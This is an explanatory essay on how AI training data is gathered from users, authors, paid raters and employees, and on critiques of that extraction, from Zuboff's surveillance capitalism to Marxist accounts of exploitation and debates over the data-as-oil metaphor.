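# Data extraction in AI: who supplies the data, who profits and who gets the credit

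## Where AI's data comes from and what critics mean by extraction

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), data extraction means obtaining data from people on terms they did not set, usually with little consent or pay. Engineers often use the term neutrally, for any step that pulls usable records out of a source. Critics use it to accuse the companies behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude of building valuable systems out of other people's writing, habits and labour, and keeping most of the proceeds. Common replies are that the material was public, that users accepted the terms of service, or that the workers took the job.

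Those replies answer different complaints. A novelist, a Facebook user, a paid rater and an office worker each supply something different, which enters the system at a different point.

### Building a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, which developers set in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the program. At each point, the program assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote, then adjusts the program's numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Given "the kettle began to", an early version might give "boil" a 5% probability, and a little more after the correction. After trillions of corrections, the program can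 continue almost any kind of text and has absorbed a good deal of grammar, fact and programming. Some of the training text is synthetic data, meaning that other AI models generated it, and people wrote most of the rest.

According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which European Union law requires, the company trained its model Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that its own crawler (a program that visits and copies websites) gathered between March 2024 and July 2026. It also used licensed collections, other private datasets and text from physical documents.

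A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions, so a request for a recipe may produce a list of other recipe requests. Post-training, the later stage, uses human examples, ratings and tasks to shape the model's behaviour. In a common version, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. Other people then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second program to predict those choices and adjusts the language model towards answers that the second program scores highly. One rater's preference can therefore affect replies to requests that the rater never saw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes engaging workers through data work platforms to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and test the model by trying to make it misbehave.

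Developers now also want agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. Ordinary text is a poor guide here, because hardly anyone writes down where they clicked. So developers record people working. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open research project, sets out the procedure:

1. A tool runs in the background on a worker's own computer. It captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and a structured description of the buttons and menus on display.
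2. A typical task produces thousands of tiny movements, too many to train on efficiently. Software condenses them into a short series of meaningful actions.
3. The software pairs each action with a frame from the video that represents the state of the screen.
4. The worker reviews and edits the recording, then submits it with an instruction describing the overall goal.

The model can then train on the pairs, learning to predict the next action from the goal and the screen, much as it learns to predict the next word in pretraining. For *CUA-Suite* (2026), a later collection, annotators completed more than 10,000 such demonstrations across 87 applications. Human experts based the tasks on what they would do at work.

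### Four human sources

The people behind all this material fall into four groups, though one person can belong to several.

Users supply data through their behaviour. When someone asks Claude to fix code and presses the thumbs-down button, they send Anthropic feedback, and the company may then train on the session. It may also train on the chats and coding sessions of users who have chosen to allow it. Companies were already using behavioural data before chatbots, for example by logging clicks to target advertisements.

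Authors, artists and programmers supply published works. A volunteer who writes a manual for free software and puts it online has probably written training text, because Anthropic lists technical documentation and open-source software among the content it crawled.

Paid data workers, such as raters who read two answers and pick one, do work that exists only because a developer wants data.

Employees supply recordings of their ordinary work. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of their screens. In a memo, it told them they could "help our models get better simply by doing their daily work", according to *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Meta later suspended the programme. Business Standard's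 *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) noted that by September the company had not explained whether it ever trained a model on the recordings.

The boundary between the groups can move. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* pointed out that Facebook's users had long had their every click monitored, and that its staff now faced the same monitoring. Anthropic says it may train on data from its employees' use of internal models. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists data from users, human trainers and researchers, along with public data, partners' data and synthetic data.

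It is harder to establish how much each group contributes. Anthropic's summary gives a single size range for all text, with no breakdown by source. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, who grade these European disclosures, have found 80 of them. They also list 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, appear to need a summary but lack one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summary for Claude Opus 5 a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. Some much smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias, earn top marks, so fuller disclosure is possible. The EU's template includes a question about which domains a developer crawled, but no provider had named the specific websites as of August 2026, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A writer usually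 cannot find out from these documents whether a model was trained on her site.

### Taking, underpaying and other charges

Datafication, the mildest of the critics' terms, means turning human activity into digital records that can be counted and sold. Mejias and Couldry (2019), in *Datafication*, trace the word to a 2013 review of "big data" by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier. They stress that data does not exist until someone decides what to record and in which categories. A taxi ride or a chat with a friend becomes data only when a system logs it. The word does not by itself accuse anyone, since a runner who times her own laps has datafied them. Mejias and Couldry accept that communities can collect data by consent, but object to how corporations and states do it.

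Appropriation and exploitation are two accusations that are easily confused. Appropriation means taking something of value without its source agreeing to an exchange, while exploitation means gaining unfairly from an exchange that did take place.

Suppose a medical translator has published a glossary on her website. One company copies it into a training set without asking. A second company hires her to correct machine translations at $6 an hour, when the same work normally pays $30. The first company appropriated her glossary, whereas she agreed to work for the second, so the complaint against the second concerns the low pay and whatever pressure led her to accept it. Doubling her wage would not address the copying, and a legal right to refuse copying would not address the wage, since she was already free to turn the job down. Her agreement does not fully answer the complaint about pay, which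 may be fair even if she is better off with the bad job than with none.

Real deals can be harder to classify, because a middleman often stands between the person and the developer. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) collects publicly reported licensing deals from 2020 to 2025. In one, HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with the author. That is an exchange, and an author who thinks $2,500 is too little is arguing about price. In another, Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. The users receive nothing, though they accepted terms of service that let Reddit do this. Much of the dispute between critics and companies is about whether accepting those terms counts as agreeing to an exchange.

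Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 paid the original creators. The other 17 include News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, but News Corp's journalists had already drawn salaries for their articles. Reddit's users also received none of the new money, and they have a stronger claim to have gone unpaid because they had earned no wage for their posts.

Accumulation by dispossession, a broader idea, is the geographer David Harvey's term for gaining wealth by taking what others held rather than by producing it. The classic case is enclosure, in which landowners fenced off fields that villagers had used in common. Critics who apply the term to AI claim that the whole industry's wealth comes in large part from material other people made or shared, and only partly from what the companies built. Mejias and Couldry similarly describe datafication as a new form of extractivism,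 a word for economies that remove resources from a place for the benefit of others.

### A short history of the critique

The argument is older than modern AI. In April 2000 Tiziana Terranova, who taught cultural studies at the University of East London, posted an essay to an internet mailing list. She argued in *Free labor* (Terranova, 2000) that users' unpaid, voluntary labour was the most consistent trait of the internet economy. She was referring to people who built websites, modified software and wrote to mailing lists. The version republished as *Free Labor* (2003) opens with America Online, an internet provider that relied on some 15,000 volunteers. In 1999 seven of them asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages for years of hosting chat rooms.

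Terranova described such labour as "voluntarily given and unwaged, enjoyed and exploited", all at the same time. She did not think the company had simply tricked the people doing it, and she rejected the idea that business had imposed itself on an innocent culture from outside. Her essay therefore does not easily support a plain charge of theft. But it still bears on AI, partly because web crawlers would later gather writing such as amateur websites and open mailing lists for pretraining.

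In 2006 the British mathematician Clive Humby gave American advertisers a speech titled "Data is the new oil", according to *Data as a commodity*, a page from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. Humby's slogan was about opportunity. Critics later used it to make the opposite point, and many came to reject the comparison because it makes data look like a natural deposit.

Several books followed between 2017 and 2021. Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism* (2017) treated data as a raw material that platforms extract from their users. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's *Radical Markets* (2018) proposed that people's data contributions should count as paid work. In 2019, Shoshana Zuboff published a book on surveillance capitalism, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias published one on data colonialism, and Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri published one on the hidden workers behind automated services. Kate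 Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) extended the argument to minerals and energy.

Most of these works were about systems that sorted, ranked or predicted. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the best-known kind of AI became a program that writes. Until then, critics had typically complained about the use of records of behaviour, which few people think of as something they made. Now novelists, illustrators and programmers could see a product trained on work like theirs produce the kind of work they sold. Much of the dispute moved to copyright, and websites joined in. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Meta's programme in 2026 extended the dispute to salaried office staff.

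### Consent, payment, gain and loss

Whether any of these charges fits a particular case depends on four facts: whether the people who supplied the data agreed, whether they were paid, whether they lost anything, and whether the taker gained.

People whose data is used for AI have agreed to it to different degrees. A data worker accepts a specific task, while someone who joined Reddit in 2010 accepted general terms long before anyone sold posts to train chatbots. Meta's employees at first had no way to opt out.

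Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an implicit exchange in which platforms offer free or subsidised services and take data rights in return. A search engine or free chatbot has value to its users, so calling those users "unpaid" can be an overstatement, though the service may not be worth as much as the data.

AI developers clearly gain from the data they take, but it is hard to see how much they gain from any one person's data. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, a 100,000-word book comes to about 130,000 tokens, or less than one part in 75 million of a 10-trillion-token training set. Token counts don't measure value, and a rare medical text may matter far more than its length suggests. Still, most individual shares are so small that developers can call each contribution negligible, even though the contributors are indispensable as a group.

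Loss is the hardest of the four to show because data is non-rival, meaning many people can use it at once without using it up. The translator still has her glossary after the company copies it, whereas villagers shut out of a common field lost the field itself. She may have lost clients who now use the model, or a licence fee she could have charged. Meta's staff worried that passwords and immigration documents would appear in the recordings, and that they were training their own replacements. Harvey's term depends on losses of this kind, since a company that copies data and leaves its source no worse off has not dispossessed anyone, even if it should have asked permission.

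## Why critics reject the comparison of data with oil

Critics object to comparing data with oil mainly because the comparison makes data look like something nobody has a claim to, which would mean companies could take it without permission.

Clive Humby's remark was narrower than the slogan it produced. According to Wang's *A Three-Fold Logical Critique* (2026), he said that crude oil is valuable but useless until someone turns it into gas, plastic or chemicals, and that data likewise needs analysis. Later speakers mostly kept the idea of data as a resource but left out the need to refine it. The World Economic Forum called personal data the new oil in 2011, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, added that it was also the new gold. Stark and Hoffmann's *The language we use to describe data* lists similar but looser phrases, in which data comes in floods and tsunamis and people mine,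 bank and clean it. Most of these words suggest that data exists before anyone collects it.

### From a click to a training example

The critics reply that people make data. Suppose a woman in a mountain town asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. It answers "six minutes", which is about right at sea level. Water boils at a lower temperature where she lives, so her egg comes out runny, and she clicks the thumbs-down button. Her click may end up in a training set, but only after several strangers have made decisions about it.

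A designer chooses the buttons, which let a user approve or disapprove of an answer but not mark it as nearly right. She then has to pick a reason from a menu. Nobody thought to include "wrong for where I live", so she picks "inaccurate". An engineer decides what to save with the click, perhaps the conversation and the date but not her location, which the company leaves out to protect her privacy. An analyst sets rules for cleaning the records, perhaps discarding users who vote on every reply. Finally, somebody decides what the click will represent in training, and the record becomes a question, an answer and the label "bad".

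The record no longer includes the altitude. A model trained on many such records might learn to avoid an answer that is correct for most of the people who ask. Her neighbour, who got the same reply and closed the window, doesn't appear in the data. Puschmann and Burgess (2014), in *Metaphors of Big Data*, describe a similar gap on social media, which records posts and likes but not listening.

Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson, in their introduction to *“Raw Data” Is an Oxymoron* (2013), argue that all data are already "cooked" by human choices. They compare data with a photograph. A camera records light mechanically, but the photographer chooses where to stand and what to leave outside the frame. Even astronomers have had to make such choices. To calculate how the moon's motion changes over the centuries, some read classical authors closely and judged which accounts of eclipses they could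 trust.

This part of the critique is hard to dispute. Gitelman and Jackson expected little disagreement and meant their title as "a friendly reminder". But the critique proves less than it may seem to, because a record made by people isn't necessarily wrong or unfairly taken. A thermometer reading, for example, depends on someone's choice of scale and location but can still be accurate.

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (2017) that human choices still shape data when software finds patterns nobody defined in advance. Whether someone prefers burgers or sushi may not matter to how a program works, she writes, but its designers still built it to gather evidence of spending and attention. She also notes that companies often ask people to sort themselves by choosing from a list, as the woman with the egg had to.

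The argument applies better to clicks than to novels. Developers choose which web pages to crawl and which to filter out, but the text on those pages already existed. Calling that text "raw material" is misleading for the simpler reason that somebody wrote it.

### Who owns a raw material

Puschmann and Burgess studied business and technology writing about big data, mostly from 2012, and found two recurring metaphors. One presents data as a natural force that people must control, the other as food or fuel that companies consume. In the first, they argue, data can act as capital "with no persistent ties to their creator". Both metaphors also mislead about the economics. More data won't automatically improve a prediction the way more water irrigates more crops. Data is also non-rival, meaning that one company's use leaves it available to others, while fuel is gone once burned. Puschmann and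 Burgess acknowledge that their sample was small, and it shows how people talked about data rather than the effects of that talk. Watson, in an essay also called *Metaphors of Big Data*, adds that many of these phrases came from the data industry and reached newspapers through its conferences.

Cohen connects the language to property. In copyright law, the public domain consists of works and ideas that anyone may use without permission. She argues that companies treat personal information as a new public domain, which she calls "biopolitical" because they use it to sort and manage whole populations. This treatment assumes that the supply is practically endless and that nobody has a prior claim to it. Cohen finds both assumptions in the European settlement of America, where colonists did not count the native inhabitants' occupation of the land as ownership.

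Companies treat data about people's clicks as free to take, though no law declared it so. Cohen traces the practice to 1994, when Lou Montulli of the browser company Netscape developed the cookie, a small piece of code that lets a website recognise a returning visitor. Until then, a company needed an existing relationship with customers to gather new data about them. Cookies let anyone with a server do it. Bills to restrict such tracking died in committee in three successive sessions of the US Congress. The Federal Trade Commission relied instead on notice and consent, which in practice meant a long privacy policy that few people read.

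Once a company has collected the data, it owns it or comes close to owning it. Firms that trade in personal records use secrecy agreements and trade secret law to keep rivals out, which Cohen compares with enclosure. She sees a precedent in the case of John Moore, a leukaemia patient whose doctor used cells from his removed spleen to develop a valuable patented cell line. In 1990 California's Supreme Court refused to treat the spleen as Moore's property, though it let him sue over the lack of informed consent. It saw no similar problem with the researchers' patent. On Cohen's reading, the company owns the product it makes from a person's input, which nobody can own.

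The company's two positions are consistent only if data falls under something like the old rule for wild fish, which belong to nobody until someone catches them. To call data a raw material is to assume that rule without arguing for it.

Oil is a poor example of an ownerless thing, because a company that wants to drill normally needs rights from a landowner or a state and often pays royalties. If governments treated data like oil, collectors would owe somebody money. Google's chief financial officer has instead compared data with sunlight, which Jung, in *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud*, takes to imply that data is inexhaustible and "owner-less". That comparison suits collectors better. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against the idea that data is a free raw material than against the comparison with oil in particular.

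### Data as capital

In *When data is capital* (2019), Sadowski proposes replacing the term "data mining" with "data manufacturing". He argues that data is a form of capital, whereas most writers treat it as a commodity, a thing for sale.

Karl Marx distinguished two kinds of exchange. In the first, a worker sells her labour for money and buys coffee, and the exchange ends there. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, from commodity to money to commodity. In the second, a capitalist starts with money, buys a commodity and sells it for more money (M–C–M′), then begins again, because the aim is to have more. Sadowski thinks companies now collect data in the same way, building products that generate data and using that data to build products that generate more. A firm can sometimes turn the data into money, much as a graduate can turn a degree into a salary.

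This would explain some otherwise puzzling behaviour. Companies used to delete records because storage cost money, but now they keep them without a use in mind. In 2017 the appliance maker Whirlpool asked the US government for tariffs against LG and Samsung, which were selling internet-connected appliances cheaply. Sadowski says the Korean firms kept prices low because they expected to profit from the data. The same year Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had held senior posts at Google and Baidu, said that large companies sometimes launch products "not for the revenue, but for the data".

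But Ng went on to say that they make money from the data through a different product, which is still a plan for profit, though a slower one. Reddit's old posts became saleable as training text years after users wrote them, which shows why hoarding data can be a reasonable bet. Sadowski's stronger claim, that accumulation becomes a motive in itself, would need evidence of firms that keep collecting data after they stop expecting a return.

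He calls collection "extraction" when a company takes data "without meaningful consent and fair compensation". He argues that clicking "agree" is closer to giving in than to consenting, since users can't negotiate the terms and can hardly read them. He cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters in a year would take 76 eight-hour days. On compensation, he asks what people receive, if anything, and how that compares with what the company gains.

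Many data brokers, which trade in personal records, fail Sadowski's test of fair compensation because they give people nothing. Facebook and Google provide a service, so judging them requires comparing its value to users with what the companies gain, which is difficult. A large gap might reflect unfair terms, but it might also reflect the cost of engineers and servers, or the extra value that records gain in bulk. Sadowski doesn't say how large a gap is unfair. His definition also combines two complaints, appropriation and exploitation, that don't always occur together. A data worker might understand and accept her contract but earn too little, and it isn't clear whether he would call that extraction.

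Jung borrows another category, the economic historian Karl Polanyi's "fictitious commodity". Polanyi used it for land, labour and money, which people buy and sell although nobody produced them for sale. The term suits a conversation between friends that a platform turns into advertising data, but not the screen recordings that annotators make for AI agents, since those exist only because a developer wants them.

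### What a record takes from people

Some critics answer talk of a weightless "cloud" by pointing to the lithium, electricity and click work behind it. In *Is data material?*, Pieper (2025) welcomes this criticism but thinks it concedes too much. If only the mines and the labour are material, data itself stays immaterial, which is the view those critics oppose. Pieper argues that data extraction is a material process in its own right and should not be reduced to mining or labour.

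The argument depends on abstraction, which here means reducing something to the few properties a technology can use. TikTok might record how long someone watches certain kinds of video and build a profile from that. The profile omits nearly everything about the person, and it needn't be accurate as long as it keeps them watching. Pieper takes the idea of a "real abstraction" from the philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel. By swapping apples for linen, two people treat the goods as equal in value, whatever they think. Similarly, a platform that acts on a crude profile gives it real effects, even if nobody believes the profile captures the person.

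To identify what people lose through extraction, Pieper asks what would have existed without it. There would be no record of viewing times, but the viewer would still have had those hours and could have spent them with friends. People can't get time back, so this is a loss that copying alone doesn't cause. The argument applies best to apps designed to hold attention. It applies less well to the translator in the earlier example, who wrote her glossary for her own reasons and lost no time when a company copied it.

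Pieper's view also weakens the contrast between data and oil. On this account, nature doesn't come divided into resources either. People create a resource when they pick out some useful chemical properties and ignore the surrounding ecosystem, so oil is no more "found" than data is. The comparison still fails on other grounds. Unlike an oil field, the woman with the egg may well have an opinion about who uses her chats.

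### Mines, factories and useful metaphors

The technology writer Nicholas Carr objects to the mining metaphor even when the industry's opponents use it. In *I am a data factory (and so are you)*, on his blog Rough Type, he argues that ore lies in the ground, whereas people produce data by walking, shopping and texting. Anyone who pictures people as mines will ask who owns the mine. Carr was partly responding to the journalist Ben Tarnoff, who had proposed nationalising data as some countries have nationalised their oil.

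Carr thinks this leaves out how platforms use design to steer what people do, and so what data they produce. A new owner could keep the same compulsive software running. If that owner were the state, citizens might only exchange commercial surveillance for state surveillance. Carr's point about design is good, and Pieper's TikTok example supports it. But the factory metaphor is awkward because it treats texting a friend as work done for Facebook.

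An essay on the website Bot Populi rejects the comparison of data with labour, warning that paying people for data would put a price on friendships and hobbies, and would pay least to those whose attention advertisers value least. The essay also questions whether metaphors for data should be judged by their accuracy. It argues that they all oversimplify, so people with little power should choose one that helps them resist. It favours "decisional autonomy", the freedom to make one's own decisions.

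The argument that the oil comparison is useful has some merit. The comparison led Tarnoff to the idea of public ownership, and *The Economist*, which depicted technology companies as oil platforms on a 2017 cover, also published a suggestion that governments run parts of the data economy as public infrastructure. But judging metaphors by their usefulness would also justify Google's use of the sunlight metaphor, since it serves Google well. Critics who want to say that Google is wrong about data, and not just that its interests differ from theirs, have to consider whether a metaphor is accurate.

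### China's "factor of production" and the question of ownership

China's leadership adopted a different official description in 2020, when it listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Unlike simply calling data a raw material, this came with an effort to define rights. A policy document of December 2022 did not settle who owns data outright, but it distinguished three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made with it. The aim was to get more data into use and trade.

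Wang, a lecturer in Marxism at Hangzhou Dianzi University, keeps the official term but attacks the oil comparison as an ideological tool of Western capitalism. He divides the comparison's history into three stages. In the first, talk of "refining" data hides the work of the users who generate it and the staff who analyse it. In the second, calling data a "resource" treats it as ownerless, as colonial lawyers once treated inhabited land. Other critics develop this parallel into a theory of data colonialism. The third stage is monopoly. Standard Oil bought 22 of Cleveland's 26 refineries within six weeks in 1872, and Wang argues that large platforms reach a similar position because users bring data, which improves the service and attracts more users.

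The charge of ideology is weakest for the monopoly stage, because people usually compare a company with Standard Oil to criticise it. Wang also blames only American companies, whereas Jung includes Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that present data as free for the taking.

Wang wants the people to own, share and govern data in common, which goes further than a policy that lets companies process data and sell the results. His argument that data is valuable because of the labour in it seems to give the best claim to the particular users and workers who supplied that labour. Common ownership fits better with his other argument, that data doesn't run out and many people can share it.

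Anyone who argues from "people make data" to a conclusion about ownership faces the same difficulty. The woman with the runny egg helped make her record, but so did the company's paid designer, engineer and analyst. A company could accept everything Gitelman and Jackson say and still argue that it should keep the data because it manufactured it. Cohen notes that data brokers already advertise their "proprietary" methods as if they had created value where none existed. The critique refutes the claim that collectors merely found the data, but it doesn't establish which of the people who helped make it should own it.

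Arguments about who should control data conflict. The Bot Populi essay opposes individual property rights because people who can sell their privacy can lose it, and those with the least power would get the worst deals. Carr distrusts state ownership. *Biopolitical Opportunities*, a response to Cohen's later book *Between Truth and Power*, is more hopeful about the state and argues that governments can use the data companies have extracted to pursue equality and distributive justice.

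Cohen distinguishes a public domain from a commons, which suggests that ownership may not be the only question to settle. Anyone may take from a public domain and owe nothing, whereas a commons has members, who may accept duties about how they use the resource and face penalties for abusing it. Under such rules, a developer might still train on the complaint about the egg, but only on conditions that the people supplying such complaints had helped to set.

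## How users' behaviour becomes a company asset

Companies that hold records of people's behaviour already treat them as assets, regardless of who ought to own them. Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism is the best-known explanation of how this came about, and her main example is Google's early search engine.

### From search logs to advertisements

From the start, Google logged what people searched for. According to Zuboff, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, the company at first treated these logs as waste and didn't store them carefully. Then it found that the logs could improve the search engine.

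Suppose a woman in 2000 searches Google for "sore knee running". She skips the first two results, clicks the third and doesn't come back. If thousands of others do the same, Google can move that result to the top, so the next runner finds it sooner. Zuboff calls this the behavioural value reinvestment cycle. The value people create by searching returns to them as better results, which leaves the company with nothing to sell.

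After the dot-com crash, Google's investors wanted revenue. The company already sold advertisements, but advertisers chose which search terms their ads appeared beside. Google began using its logs to match ads to searches. Zuboff calls the data used for this matching "behavioural surplus", meaning data about users beyond what a company needs to serve them. Software turns the surplus into "prediction products", estimates of what people will do. Her book describes Google selling these in a market that "trades exclusively in future behavior".

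The predictions are worth money because Google can use them to choose which ad to show. Suppose a shoe shop offers $1 for each click and a physiotherapist offers 50 cents. If Google predicts from its logs that 1% of people with sore knees will click on the shoe ad and 5% on the physiotherapist's, it can expect to earn an average of 1 cent each time it shows the shoe ad and 2.5 cents each time it shows the physiotherapist's. The advertisers in this example buy clicks and never see the predictions, so Zuboff's talk of selling predictions is slightly imprecise.

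Google's revenue grew from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, and Zuboff attributes this growth to behavioural surplus. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, emphasised the automated auctions in which advertisers bid for space. More people were also using the web each year, so behavioural surplus probably doesn't explain all of the growth.

To make better predictions, companies need more data, and eventually more kinds of data. Zuboff thinks this is why they went from collecting data on websites to collecting it in homes and cars. Amazon agreed to put its Echo speakers in nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas resort, and by 2018 it had deals with builders to install speakers in the ceilings of new houses.

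The weakest part of the theory is the word "surplus". Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, points out that improving a search engine doesn't use data up, so none is left over. Google can use the runner's click both to reorder its results and to pick an ad. Zuboff has really distinguished two uses of data, which may involve the same records. A law that let companies keep only the data they need to improve their services might therefore let Google keep everything it now uses for advertising.

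### Users as unpaid workers

Zuboff calls users a natural source of free raw material rather than workers. She means this as an accusation, but her description is close to the one that critics of the oil metaphor reject. Some Marxists argue instead that using a platform is work.

The communications scholar Dallas Smythe argued in 1977 that since commercial television stations give their programmes away, their product must be the audience, which they sell to advertisers. He saw watching as a form of unpaid labour. *Dallas Smythe Today* (Fuchs, 2012) extends this argument to social media, where people also write posts, upload photographs and leave a trail of data. Fuchs argues that they have little choice about joining because so much of social life happens on these platforms. The company then owns the data they produce and keeps the profit.

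Marx measured exploitation by comparing the value that workers produce beyond their wages with the wages themselves:

e = s / v

Here e is the rate of exploitation, s is surplus value and v is variable capital, Marx's name for what an employer spends on wages. If a worker adds $100 of value in a day and earns $50, then s is also $50 and e is 1, or 100%. If her wage falls to $10, s rises to $90 and e to 9. As v approaches zero, e grows without limit. Facebook pays its users no wage, so Fuchs concludes that it exploits them infinitely.

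The infinite rate doesn't show how much each user contributes. Someone who posts once a year has the same rate as someone who posts all day, provided that each adds something to Facebook's profit. Fuchs says that users and paid staff create the surplus together, but he doesn't work out how much comes from each group. For users and staff combined, the rate is finite because the staff earn salaries.

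If using Facebook was work, his own figures imply that it was very unproductive. Users spent 10.5 billion minutes a day on the site in January 2011. At that rate, they would spend about 64 billion hours a year, as much as 35 million people working full time. Facebook's revenue in 2011 exceeded its costs by $1.756 billion, or less than three cents for each of those hours.

Other Marxists doubt that users' activity is the kind of work that can be exploited. Michael Lebowitz objected to Smythe in 1986 that surplus value comes from wage labour, and that media companies merely take a share of the surplus produced in other industries. Fuchs replies that, on this view, slaves and unpaid houseworkers could not be exploited. That is a good answer to the claim that exploitation requires a wage, but slaves and houseworkers do things that somebody else needs done, whereas a woman who messages her sister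 on Facebook is mostly doing it for the two of them.

Fuchs (2015) acknowledges that some writers think users' activity only helps companies sell goods and creates no value of its own. Kangal (2016) goes further, arguing in *The Karl Marx Problem in Contemporary New Media Economy* that Fuchs misapplies Marx on several points, including the rate of exploitation.

### Free services as payment

Many economists would say that the wage isn't zero, because users receive search, maps, email and social networks without paying for them. Zuboff denies that this is an exchange. In a passage of her book that The New Atlantis quotes, she calls the services "hooks" that lure people into a system for extracting their data. But a service can lure people in and still benefit them, just as shoppers benefit from the cheap milk a supermarket may sell to attract them.

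Fuchs objects instead that nobody can buy food with access to Facebook. He still tries out the economists' view by treating everything Facebook spends as a wage paid to its users in kind. The company's costs in 2011 were $1.955 billion. Fuchs gives the resulting rate of exploitation as 111%, but he divided costs by profit. His formula requires dividing profit by costs, which gives about 90%. Because the costs include servers as well as wages, even this figure is closer to what Marx called the rate of profit than to his rate of exploitation.

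Facebook pays its users in kind, by giving them a service. Like the meals a restaurant gives its waiters, the service has value but can't be used to pay rent. Facebook's spending on the service is a poor measure of its value to users, because even a service that is cheap to provide can be worth a lot to someone whose family lives abroad, while someone who wishes she could stop scrolling may get nothing from it.

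The economists' reply is strongest against the claim that users get nothing. It doesn't show that the terms are fair, and it applies only to uses of data that were part of the bargain. For people who joined Facebook in its early years, those uses can hardly have included training a chatbot.

### An ordinary business or a landlord

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks Zuboff has mistaken ordinary capitalism for a new kind. In *Capitalism New Clothes*, a set of excerpts from his review of her book, he accepts that advertising gives companies a reason to collect ever more data. But he objects that she never explains how the digital economy as a whole produces value, and so can't show that user data is the main source of it.

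Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, calls her approach "user-ism" and compares Google with Spotify. Both offer a free product, sell advertising alongside it and collect plenty of data. Yet Spotify lost $810 million in 2020, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. Morozov attributes the difference to Spotify having to pay for music. It spent $10 billion on licensing deals between 2006 and 2018, whereas Google pays most publishers nothing for the pages it indexes. On this view, Google produces search results much as Ford produced cars, but gets its parts for free, and the people with the best claim to payment are those who wrote the pages.

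Free indexing can't fully explain Google's earnings either, because rival search engines also index pages without paying for them and earn far less. Google's larger store of data about searches is one plausible reason for the difference. Zuboff could also agree that Google is a capitalist firm like any other and still object to how it obtains its data. Morozov's argument is stronger as a correction to her economics than as a defence of Google, which he doesn't intend it to be.

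Other critics say that platforms mainly collect rent, meaning income from controlling access to something rather than from producing it. The economist Duncan Foley gives the example of a waterfall's owner, who can charge factories for its power and so take a share of their profits without making anything. The French economist Cédric Durand applies similar reasoning to technology companies, comparing their stores of data to the holdings of feudal lords.

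Morozov replies that a company living off rent doesn't need to do research. Alphabet spent $27.5 billion on research and development in 2020, which is hard to explain if it could have earned the same money without it. But a company can invest heavily and also charge more than it otherwise could because it controls something its rivals can't copy. Morozov himself accepts that Google's data holdings merit a discussion of rent. Durand (2025) was still answering Morozov last December, in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*

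In *Data Economy*, a third Marxist account, Bolaño and Zanghelini (2025) argue that raw data has no value in Marx's sense, because software has only detached it from the people it describes. It gains value when paid staff turn it into something useful, such as a report that shows a construction company where to build. If that is right, Fuchs is wrong to say that users produce a valuable commodity whenever they go online.

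On this account, raw data can still make money because it can act as fictitious capital, Marx's term for a claim on future income, such as a share priced on its expected dividends. Investors might pay more for a company with a huge archive of conversations, even if nobody has yet found a profitable use for the archive. Bolaño and Zanghelini come closest to the rent argument when they discuss Uber, which they say takes part of its drivers' income without paying them a wage.

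These theories differ on where the money comes from, and so on who could claim a share of it. They matter less to someone who simply objects to a company using her posts, because her complaint is the same whether the company earns profit or rent.

### Posts and chats as training data

Most of this debate was about advertising, in which a company uses people's behaviour to predict what they will do. Developers of generative models can use it to produce answers for other people. If the runner with the sore knee posts on a forum about the exercises that helped her, an advertiser learns that she might buy new shoes. A developer can train a model on the same post, and the model may then pass her advice on to a stranger who pays the developer for a subscription.

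Zuboff's distinction between data that improves a service and surplus data is a poor guide to whether people would agree to having their data used to train AI. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' chats is improving the service those people use, as the early Google she approves of did. Meta's use of Facebook posts to train a language model looks more like surplus, because Facebook doesn't need a language model to show people their friends' photos. Yet someone who has described her medical history to a chatbot may mind having that history used for training far more than someone whose public holiday photos end up in Meta's training set.

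Meta's plan to train its model on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram led to a long dispute there. The company told the DPC, Ireland's data protection regulator, about the plan in March 2024. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. That month the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed 11 complaints against it, according to its *Annual Report 2024 out now!* (2025).

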